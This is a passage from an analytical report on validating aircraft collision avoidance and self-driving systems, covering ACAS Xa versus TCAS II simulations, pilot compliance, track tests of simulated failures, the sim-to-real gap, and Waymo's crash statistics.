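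This method assumes that an altimeter error changes only the calculated distance. But the collision avoidance system uses the same altimeter, so the error can also change its advice. Stroeve, a researcher at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, tested how much this matters by including the errors in the simulation itself.

The main tests used four sets of 50,000 encounters, all of which would have ended in a near collision without a warning system. Stroeve simulated each encounter 20 times with different random errors, giving a million runs per set. The next table shows how far the conventional estimate of near collisions fell below the simulated result when only the altimeters had errors.

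| Aircraft movements | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 5% too low | 39% too low |
| Changes in vertical speed | 7% too low | 17% too low |
| Both | 5% too low | 9% too low |

The 39% figure is rough because it is based on only 66 near collisions in a million runs. However, the conventional method underestimated the risk more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II in three of the four sets, and it did so again when Stroeve included errors in the other sensors. The fourth set, where the aircraft flew straight, had almost no near collisions to compare.

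One encounter shows why the conventional method can fail. Only one crew responded, and Stroeve varied only the sensor errors between runs. In one run, TCAS issued advisories to level off and then climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart. In another, it issued advisories to keep descending and then descend faster, and the aircraft passed 53 feet apart. Adding a typical altimeter error to either result would not have predicted the other. Of the 20 runs of this encounter, 13 ended in a near collision with TCAS and 5 with ACAS Xa.

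Stroeve suggests that the larger bias for ACAS Xa may come from how it was developed. If engineers adjusted the costs to improve results from the conventional method, the table may have become especially good at situations that the method underestimates. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it would be a reason to check an optimised system with a simulation that its developers did not use to tune it, as Stroeve's paper on agent-based modelling recommends.

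### When pilots do not respond as expected

Simulations usually assume that a pilot responds exactly as ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, specifies. The pilot reacts to the first advisory after 5 seconds and accelerates vertically at 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. For later advisories, the delay is 2.5 seconds.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, 25 seconds before the closest point of approach. With the standard response, it will have climbed about 460 feet by then. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to react instead of 5, it will have climbed only about 335 feet.

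Stroeve tested several kinds of response. The table shows how many near collisions occurred per 10,000 encounters, all of which would have been near collisions without a collision avoidance system. The last two columns cover encounters with both turns and changes in vertical speed.

| Conditions | Straight: TCAS II | Straight: ACAS Xa | Complex: TCAS II | Complex: ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sensors, standard response | 0 | 0 | 31 | 20 |
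| Sensor errors, standard response | 0.01 | 0 | 39 | 34 |
| Sensor errors, varied timing and acceleration | 0.2 | 0 | 46 | 49 |
| Same, but each crew has a 10% chance of ignoring its first advisory and usually follows a later one | 12 | 14 | 76 | 95 |
| Same, but each crew has a 10% chance of ignoring all its advisories | 111 | 103 | 195 | 211 |

In the complex encounters, ACAS Xa had 38% fewer near collisions than TCAS when everything worked as specified. Sensor errors reduced this advantage to 13%, and with realistic variation in pilots' timing, ACAS Xa did slightly worse than TCAS.

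The difference between the systems was small compared with the effect of crews ignoring advisories. On straight paths, almost all the near collisions in the last row came from the 1% of cases in which neither crew responded. The conventional calculation omits these cases because it combines only simulations in which one or both crews respond. With a response rate of 90%, it would predict about 5 near collisions per 10,000 for TCAS on straight paths instead of 111.

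Like ReSonAte's model of barriers, the 1% figure is based on the assumption that failures are independent. Good visibility could make both crews more likely to rely on their own eyes and ignore advisories at the same time, though it might also help them avoid each other.

These results do not show that TCAS is generally safer than ACAS Xa in complex encounters. Stroeve used a development version of ACAS Xa, left out the satellite-based position data it can use, and set every closest approach at about 12,000 feet. Straight paths were also far less common in the encounters than in real traffic. Stroeve therefore draws no final conclusion about which system is better.

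### How pilots respond in service

Measured responses differ widely between studies. Stroeve summarises four sources:

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| American radar data, 80,955 encounters that began with a climb or descend advisory | Crews responded in 62% of cases, excluding parallel approaches |
| European radar data, 1,176 advisories | Crews ignored the first advisory or did the opposite in 10% of cases, or 27% for climb and descend advisories |
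| Survey of 3,800 pilots | Crews did not follow about 11% of advisories |
| Flight data from four European airlines, 79 advisories | The average delay was close to 5 seconds, but most pilots accelerated more gently than the standard assumes |

The European study also found weak responses in 31% of cases, in which the pilot manoeuvred in the right direction but not fast enough. The study counted only advisories that lasted more than 8 seconds, so the crews had time to react, according to IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022). In the same data, some aircraft flew every day with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic advisories.

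The 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory used in Stroeve's simulations is therefore reasonable for European advisories overall but optimistic compared with the American data. If each crew independently ignored 38% of advisories, neither crew would respond in about 14% of encounters.

That calculation may be too pessimistic for a real emergency. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80% of TCAS alerts in the American data occurred during normal operations. In the survey, the most common reason for not following an advisory was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. Crews may respond more reliably when they are on a collision course and cannot see the other aircraft, but far fewer such cases are available to measure.

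ACAS Xa could improve compliance if fewer unnecessary alerts made pilots trust the remaining ones more. A simulation that assumes pilots respond to TCAS II and ACAS Xa at the same rate cannot show this benefit. A more direct solution is to let the autopilot respond, which some Airbus aircraft can already do. This would remove much of the variation in response timing, provided crews leave the automatic response on.

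### European approval and evidence from service

EASA decided that the benefits of ACAS Xa did not justify making it compulsory. In 2023 it rejected refitting the whole fleet because the cost would be high and the safety benefit minor. One respondent to its consultation then asked for a requirement covering new aircraft only. EASA replied in *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) that the gains in safety and efficiency were not proven enough to justify that either.

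European tests had also found several problems with how an earlier version of ACAS Xa would work in European airspace. Developers changed the algorithm, and EASA reports that tests in 2022 showed that the new version was suitable.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) made ACAS Xa a legal alternative to TCAS II version 7.1. The rule applies to turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5.7 tonnes at take-off or are allowed to carry more than 19 passengers. FlightGlobal reported that it would enter into force on 10 March 2025.

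The above estimates of ACAS Xa's benefit come from simulations, some of which replayed real encounters. According to EASA, no fleet carried the system in May 2023. The agency has since said that it will monitor the system's introduction.

Monitoring could test the predicted drop in advisories fairly soon. At the European rate of one advisory per 7,259 flight hours, a fleet flying 300,000 hours a year would receive about 41 advisories with TCAS and 17 if ACAS Xa reduced them by 60%. Comparing near-collision rates would take much longer, because the same fleet would have one near collision every four years at the rate Espindle and colleagues simulated for TCAS with responsive crews.

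## From simulator to test track: do predicted failures recur?

Engineers can test whether a car's simulated failure recurs by staging the same situation on a closed track, using a slow car and a dummy. Nobody can stage near collisions between airliners to check the estimates for ACAS Xa in this way. The track test shows whether simulated failures, which monitors like EvoEye learn from, resemble physical ones. Its result applies only to the staged situation, so it doesn't measure risk at a given moment or a vehicle's crash rate.

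### A hesitating pedestrian on a Californian track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test of this kind at GoMentum Station, a test facility in Concord, California. The researchers recorded part of the site with cameras and lidar and built a digital copy of its roads, kerbs, buildings and signs. The Apollo driving system controlled both the simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln MKZ.

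In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. Three settings varied: the pedestrian set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walked 4 to 7 metres before hesitating, and hesitated for 1 to 3 seconds. The safety property, written in a formal language called metric temporal logic, was

G(distance > 2.5 m)

where G means "at every moment". The distance runs from the centre of the car to the pedestrian, and the front bumper is 2.1 metres from that centre.

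About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases broke this rule. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases to run on the track: two failures, three marginal cases that passed with settings close to those of failures, and two safe cases surrounded by other safe ones. A motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road, and a person started the motor by hand when a countdown ended.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
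|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

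Of the 8 runs predicted to be unsafe, 5 were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs predicted to be safe, 14 (93.3%) were safe. Simulation therefore helped the team find real failures with only 23 track runs.

The percentages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 8 is about 24% to 91%, and even that assumes the eight results are independent, although the runs came from only two cases.

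The 93.3% figure also doesn't mean that simulation finds most failures. If only 1% of the cases that pass in simulation failed on the track, and 62.5% of the simulated failures recurred, the missed failures would still make up about 44% of all real ones, because 98% of cases pass in simulation. The track results can't confirm the 1% rate, since one failure in 15 runs is compatible with any rate from 0.2% to 32%.

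Repeated track runs of the same case varied widely. The third marginal case passed in simulation with a closest distance of 5.85 metres between car and pedestrian, but in one track run the car came within 1.94 metres, which Fremont and colleagues call a very near miss. In the second marginal case, the closest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres. The two cases that failed in simulation had the smallest average distances on the track, so the simulator identified the most dangerous cases, although it ranked the other five in the wrong order.

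Some of this variation came from starting the dummy by hand. To remove that effect, Fremont and colleagues measured the actual conditions in four track runs and simulated each run again five times under those conditions. On average, the real car's path still differed from the simulated paths at least three times as much as the simulated paths differed from one another. For example, the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope well. They conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

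They also replayed the six unsafe runs to look for causes. In four, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and passing in front. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

### Which failures transferred between two small cars

Track tests with a full-size car are slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the pedestrian scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) could run hundreds of tests because they used a car one sixteenth of full size, on an 11-metre track with a virtual copy. They trained three designs of lane-keeping neural network, each once on virtual images and once on real ones. All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

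In normal driving, the virtual and physical cars received statistically indistinguishable steering commands, but their positions in the lane differed, and the physical car took a less smooth path with more corrections. Noisier images and delays in the steering mechanism may explain this difference, which a test of the networks' outputs alone would have missed.

The researchers then altered the camera images as the cars drove, using 19 digital effects, such as blur and fog, at five strengths. The table shows how often the car left the track and could not return.

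| Effect | Tests per car | Virtual car | Physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour saturation | 45 | 21 | 36 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 6 | 8 |
| All | 285 | 152 | 191 |

The simulator greatly understated the danger from blur and changes in light, but its totals for the other effects were close to the physical car's. Even when totals are similar, results on individual tests can differ. Stocco and colleagues gave each run a severity score based on how badly the car failed and how early. The physical and virtual cars had the same score in 58% of the tests, while the physical car did worse in 27% and the virtual car in 15%.

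The bias was reversed for adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to make a network steer wrongly. They caused failures in 32 of 36 virtual tests but 22 of 36 physical ones, and the physical car never did worse than the virtual one. The researchers think that natural variation in real images makes the attacks less effective. The fog and blur were digital in both settings, so real bad weather might produce larger differences.

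The study also tested the network's uncertainty as a warning signal. The researchers ran each network several times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much the steering commands varied. Uncertainty was generally higher on the physical car than in the simulator, so its absolute level did not transfer.

Simulated uncertainty was more useful for ranking tests. The virtual car passed 86 of the tests with digital effects, but the physical car failed 25 of those. Repeating only the tests with simulated uncertainty above the median would have required 42 physical tests and found 21 of the 25 failures. A random choice of 42 would have found about 12. As an alarm for whole test runs, this threshold had a recall of 84%, a false positive rate of 34% and a precision of 50%. That is good enough for choosing which tests to repeat, but it would cause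 too many false alarms for emergency braking.

### Narrowing the gap with real sensor data

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) later looked for the cause of such disagreements. Their paper, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared four ways of testing a small car: full simulation, a real car that received simulated sensor data, mixed reality, and fully real driving. In mixed reality, the real car used its own sensors, and software inserted virtual objects into their data.

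The tests covered two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images, and the other used lidar and separate stages for perception and planning. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or lane departure.

| System and situation | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
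| Lidar system, difficult obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Simulation produced failures that did not occur in reality and missed others that did. Neither system failed in the easier situations, either in simulation or in reality.

Perception was the main cause. When given the exact positions of the obstacles, the lidar system passed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. Using a real car with simulated sensors almost eliminated errors in speed and turning but did not make the failures match. The camera network was trained on real images, which may explain why it failed on simulated ones.

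Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real-world tests in every situation, although the samples were small. They still require a physical car and space to drive, so they cannot replace simulation as a source of many inexpensive crashes.

Engineers who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, made the same distinction between perception and planning. They said that a simulator may be adequate for planning and control but unsuitable for perception, and they expected newer graphics methods to narrow the gap without closing it.

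Few studies check whether a more realistic simulator gives more accurate test results. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies, 179 of which tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Many combined simulation with real equipment or used generative models to make images more realistic. Only 34 of the 235 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported pass-or-fail results or how often a person had to take over. More realistic images may help a perception system, but that alone doesn't show that simulated and real tests would agree on whether the car is safe.

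### Three training methods and a full-size van

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) provide a small test of whether a simulator ranks driving methods correctly. They used reinforcement learning to train driving policies in the simulator CARLA, then ran two of them on a full-size Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin, without training them on real driving.

The policies had learned from a perfect overhead map of their surroundings, which a real van does not have, so the researchers built a rougher one from the van's front camera. They also changed the policies' output from direct pedal and steering commands to a desired speed and curve, which a separate controller carried out. They trained the policies for these changes in simulation before using the van.

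The three training methods differed in how they rewarded good driving. ChatScene-SAC used a reward formula written by experts, VLM-RL used a vision-language model to compare scenes with fixed descriptions of safe and dangerous driving, and DriveVLM-RL added reasoning about hazards across several images. The table shows their success rates.

| Method | Simulation, perfect map | Simulation, camera map and new controls | Van: following a car | Van: avoiding an obstacle | Van: stop sign |
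|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 27% | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 20% | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| ChatScene-SAC | 63% | 20% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

DriveVLM-RL beat VLM-RL both in simulation and on the road. This is weak evidence that simulated rankings carry over to the road, because two methods would keep the same order half the time by chance. ChatScene-SAC, which had the highest success rate with the perfect map, was not tested on the van.

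The simulated results also gave little reason to expect a large difference between DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL on the road. With the camera map, DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 8 of 30 simulated drives and VLM-RL in 6. VLM-RL even had slightly fewer collisions per route, though at higher speeds. At the real stop sign, however, a safety driver had to intervene in 16 of VLM-RL's 20 runs but only 4 of DriveVLM-RL's.

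Performance fell from 57% to 27% within the simulator, when the researchers replaced the perfect map and the controls. Success rates were higher on the road because the tasks were much easier. The van drove at no more than 15 km/h through short, isolated situations, while the simulated routes had dense traffic and traffic lights. Huang and colleagues say the two sets of rates are not directly comparable, so the experiment cannot measure how much performance changed between simulator and road.

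### Testing whether two failure rates agree

Comparisons like these need a rule for deciding when simulation and reality agree closely enough. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose one. They start with the vehicle's residual risk, measured as its probability of failure per scenario:

θ = Σ θᵢ wᵢ

Here θᵢ is the probability of failure in one type of scenario and wᵢ is how often that type occurs. The 2% failure rate in the pedestrian simulations is not a θᵢ, because the researchers spread the settings evenly over their ranges instead of matching them to how pedestrians behave.

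Let θ̂ₛ be the failure rate estimated from simulation and θ̂ᵣ the rate estimated from real tests. The simulator passes if

Pr(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − α is the required confidence. The difference has three parts:

θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ = (θ̂ₛ − θₛ) + (θₛ − θᵣ) + (θᵣ − θ̂ᵣ)

The outer terms are chance errors, which shrink with more simulated or real tests. The middle term is the simulator's bias, which only a better simulator can reduce.

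In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The difference is 1.15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.88. If a difference of up to 2 points is acceptable, the calculated probability that the rates agree is about 83%, below the required 95%.

Zhao and colleagues then double the simulated runs and get 102 near misses, a rate of 2.55%, which raises the probability to 91%. Most of that increase comes from the higher simulated rate, not the larger sample. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, even unlimited simulated runs would have raised the probability only to about 85%, because most of the chance error comes from the 500 real scenarios. In the example, the simulator passes only after engineers improve it and get 58 near misses in 2,000 runs.

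They then run it 50,000 times and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 3.0%. That interval applies only to the simulated car, and the real rate could still differ by 2 points or more, so Zhao and colleagues say engineers also need evidence about the simulator's physics and how it was developed.

The test is much weaker when failures are rare. If neither 500 real scenarios nor 2,000 simulated ones contain a crash, the two estimates match at zero, although the real rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The tolerance is also far too wide for such small risks, as with ProbGuard's sampling guarantee. Even when the two rates are equal, they may come from different failures. Zhao and colleagues add that a simulator that misses real hazards is far worse than one that produces false ones, but their formula treats both errors alike.

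### What this implies for monitors trained on simulated failures

None of these experiments tested a monitor like EvoEye on a physical car, so its performance there can only be inferred. The most serious risk is probably that the training data lacks examples of failure. In the lidar test with difficult obstacles, simulation produced no failures, while the real car failed in half its runs, so a monitor trained only on the simulated runs would have had no unsafe moments to learn from. A monitor trained only on the camera network's simulated runs would have learned to raise alarms where the real car drove safely.

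A monitor has an advantage over a prediction made before the drive because it keeps receiving new measurements. Fremont and colleagues predicted each result from three settings. When the real car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, a monitor might have warned of the danger even though the simulated run had been safe. A monitor that relied on Apollo's list of detected obstacles would have been less likely to help in the run that ended in a collision, because the pedestrian was missing from that list for at least a second.

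The results for uncertainty suggest that a monitor's ranking of situations may carry over to a real car better than its alarm threshold. Developers can measure and correct any extra false alarms with fairly little effort, since safe drives are easy to record.

Measuring a monitor's recall requires real failures. If its true recall is about 80%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 unsafe runs. At the rate in the pedestrian test, where 5 of 8 predicted failures recurred, collecting that many would take nearly 100 track runs, or about four days for a team of eight. The result would cover only one scenario and one version of the driving software.

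## Crash rates on public roads: Waymo and the simulated forecasts

Waymo's published safety figures, such as injury crashes per million miles, estimate the risk of the whole vehicle and are not scores from a runtime safety monitor.

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It published simulated results before its cars had driven enough miles to measure the rate of serious crashes, and has since recorded hundreds of millions of driverless miles. Track tests can show whether a particular simulated failure recurs, but measuring how often crashes happen requires a large fleet.

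### Replaying fatal crashes with a different driver

Proving an automated driving system's effect on fatal crashes through road driving alone would take more than 10 billion miles, according to estimates cited in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). The researchers, who worked at Waymo, instead collected records of fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo already ran a taxi service. They reconstructed how the vehicles had moved before 72 of these crashes, then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software and simulated what would have happened.

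The initiator is the road user who started the crash by doing something unexpected, such as running a red light. The responder is the one who had to react.

| Role given to Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind. Software that stops at red lights and keeps to the speed limit avoids many of the crashes that initiators cause, so the perfect score for initiators is limited evidence of skill in emergencies.

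Scanlon and colleagues ran each case only once and did not model errors in the reconstructions or variation in the software's performance. A slightly different speed or position might have changed some results, as small sensor errors did in Stroeve's simulated aircraft encounters. The sample also contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it would miss new ones caused by the software, such as a pile-up after the car stopped for no reason. The researchers therefore say their results are not a comprehensive estimate of the software's effect on safety.

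### Comparison with an attentive driver

The original drivers set a low standard, since police had reported many of them as impaired. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) compared the software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger, which no real person manages all the time. The model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), uses reaction times from human drivers in real crashes and near-crashes.

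The comparison covered 16 responder cases. It left out cars hit from behind and cases in which Waymo's software never needed an urgent manoeuvre. The software prevented 12 of the 16 crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%. The reference driver prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

The reference driver was given the Waymo car's earlier behaviour, including its speed, so the two drivers differed only in how they reacted to the danger. Together with the 2021 results, the figures imply that Waymo's software avoided 20 of the 32 responder crashes before an urgent manoeuvre was necessary, and the other 12 by braking or swerving hard. Most of the simulated benefit therefore came from careful driving beforehand, which was the same for both drivers in this comparison.

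Waymo also uses the reference driver as a pass mark when it tests new software, as Kusano (2026) describes in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. An earlier version of the paper, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), gives the procedure in more detail. Engineers build scenarios in which another road user does something surprising, such as a pedestrian jumping out of a delivery truck, and group them by type of conflict. In each group, the software should have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the reference driver. In conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, the reference driver reacts faster, which makes the test stricter.

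The test does not weight its scenarios by how often they occur in traffic, so it cannot produce a crash rate, and Kusano and colleagues say that this is not its goal. It also leaves out sensor failures and any second crash that an emergency stop might cause. Its collision count excludes impacts to the rear of the car and impacts while the car is stationary, but its count of serious-injury events includes them.

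Before each new driverless launch, Waymo checks the simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft dummies. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as occurred on the track. In most cases, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real car's position at the same moment. These conditions guard against undercounting the total number of collisions, but a simulator could still produce enough collisions while missing some of the real ones.

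### The record on public roads

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares its crashes per million miles with the company's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
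| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The human benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For the injury figure, Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would fall to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage to 74%.

The percentage reduction also varies between cities, mostly because the human benchmark does. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Like the risk ratios for aircraft, the percentage depends on the comparison as well as on the system.

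The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, with 64 such crashes. Chance variation in that count alone puts the reduction between roughly 59% and 75%.

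The researchers had to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, because companies also had to report very minor ones, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure, but the two analyses are not fully independent because both use crash reports that Waymo files with the government and mileage that Waymo supplies.

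The IIHS and Waymo estimates differ more in individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The types of crash, the years and the human benchmarks all differ, so both figures could be correct. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but this estimate is based on few miles.

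Neither analysis provides much evidence about deaths. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because its fleet has driven too few miles to detect a difference.

### Why two results of 82% do not confirm each other

In the 2021 simulations, Waymo's software avoided 82% of the crashes in which it was the responder. On public roads, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than the human benchmark. The match is a coincidence, because the first figure is a share of certain past crashes, while the second compares two crash rates.

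To get from one to the other, let h be the human crash rate, a the share of human crashes that the software avoids, and c the rate of new crashes that a human driver would not have had. Then

Waymo's crash rate = (1 − a)h + c

With h = 3.77, a = 0.82 and c = 0, the crash rate is 0.68 per million miles, about the observed rate. But a = 0.90 and c = 0.30 give the same rate. In the second case, the software avoids more of the crashes human drivers have, but causes or suffers new ones. The road record fits both cases equally well, and replaying human crashes does not measure c.

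The mix of crashes also differs. The simulations used fatal crashes from one Arizona city, while the road figures include crashes with minor injuries in five metropolitan areas. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes (88 instead of 169). Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those in the benchmark.

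Waymo's figures do not separate crashes in which its car hit another car from those in which another car hit it. If the Waymo car was hit in most of these crashes, they would resemble the three unchanged cases in the 2021 simulations. They would also fall largely outside the main purpose of the collision avoidance tests, which do not estimate whether a sudden stop leads to a rear-end crash.

Finally, the simulations tested software from 2021 or earlier, while the road record combines every version since driverless service began. About four fifths of the miles came after 2024, judging by the mileage in the IIHS study. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says the cars keep changing, which makes it difficult to draw definite conclusions from miles that older versions drove.

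Both the simulations and the road record still indicate that Waymo's cars avoid many crashes that human drivers have. To validate a numerical forecast, Waymo would have to predict the rate of a particular type of crash for a particular software version on a stated mix of roads, and then measure that rate.

### Freeway closures and the average crash rate

A fleet with a low average crash rate can still have a serious fault in one situation. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

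Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no vehicles collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

None of this contradicts the 82% figure, which covers surface streets and counts only crashes with reported injuries. A car that drives past workers in a closed lane and hits nobody adds miles to the record but no crashes. Even if the figures included freeways, the problem might barely affect them. If a fleet entered one closure every 5 million miles and each entry had a 5% chance of injuring someone, this would add only 0.01 injury crashes per million miles, or 1.5% of Waymo's present rate.

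Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier pause and corrective changes. Freeway rides gradually returned from late July, but the DMV said that the cars continued to enter construction zones. Regulators therefore need to look at particular hazards as well as the overall crash rate, and near misses can be useful evidence even when the crash record is good.

### Simulating a crash rate directly

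Some researchers want to estimate the crash rate itself by simulation. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test for independent organisations to run, partly because companies disclose little about their own tests. The test runs the vehicle's software in simulated traffic where other drivers behave dangerously more often than they do on real roads. Importance sampling, a statistical method, then corrects for the difference. For example, if the simulation makes a certain sudden cut-in 100 times as likely, each crash that follows it counts as one hundredth of a crash.

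This saves a lot of computing time, but the correction only recovers the crash rate in the original simulated traffic. If the simulated drivers rarely do anything extreme, the estimated rate will be too low, however many crashes the test produces.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, showed how large this error can be. They trained a neural network to predict each vehicle's acceleration a fifth of a second ahead and the standard deviation of that prediction. At each step, their simulator added a random deviation to the predicted acceleration and moved every vehicle.

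The most common choice for the random part is a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. It makes a deviation of more than five standard deviations extremely unlikely, at about one in 1.7 million. Chen and colleagues replaced it with what they call a shifted power law:

P(deviation larger than x) = (1 + x/a)^(1/k)

Here x is the size of the deviation, measured in predicted standard deviations, a is a positive scale, and k is a negative number that controls how quickly large deviations become rare. With a = 5 and k = −0.21, typical values in the study, the chance of a deviation larger than 5 is 2^(−4.76), or about 3.7%. Hard braking and sudden acceleration are therefore far more common than under the Gaussian distribution.

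The researchers tested both versions on traffic based on recordings from German motorways. The Gaussian version produced no crashes in 35.3 million simulated miles. At the real rate they used for comparison, about two per million miles, there would have been around 70. The power law version gave 3.1 crashes per million miles, a much better match to the real rate than zero, even though it was not fitted to crash data.

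The comparison is still rough. Chen and colleagues say that the difference between 3.1 and 2 crashes per million miles is not statistically significant, but their test statistic of 0.88 implies that the simulation covered only about 1.3 million miles and contained about four crashes. That few crashes is compatible with any rate from about 0.9 to 8 per million miles. The comparison rate also came from American crash statistics, while the recordings were made on German motorways.

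The Gaussian's shape may not be the only reason it failed. In the recordings of Waymo's cars used for a second simulation, 6.6% of deviations were larger than five predicted standard deviations, about 116,000 times the share a Gaussian predicts. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values at least five standard deviations from the mean, so the network's predicted standard deviations must often have been too small. A Gaussian with a larger standard deviation might have produced some crashes too.

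The two versions used the same recordings and network, and differed only in their assumption about rare behaviour. A simulator can therefore fit ordinary driving data well and still give an unreliable crash rate.

### Using simulation to sharpen a real measurement

Simulation can also support a real-world estimate without replacing it. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from NVIDIA and Harvard University, combines a small number of real drives with many simulated ones. It also simulates each real drive, which gives paired measurements of the same situation.

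Suppose that in 100 real drives, the closest distance to another vehicle averages 12 metres. The simulated copies of those drives average 13 metres, while thousands of other simulated drives average 11. The 100 real drives were probably easier than usual, so their average is too high. To correct it, the method subtracts a fraction of the 2-metre difference between the two simulated averages. With a fraction of 0.9, the new estimate is 12 − 0.9 × 2 = 10.2 metres.

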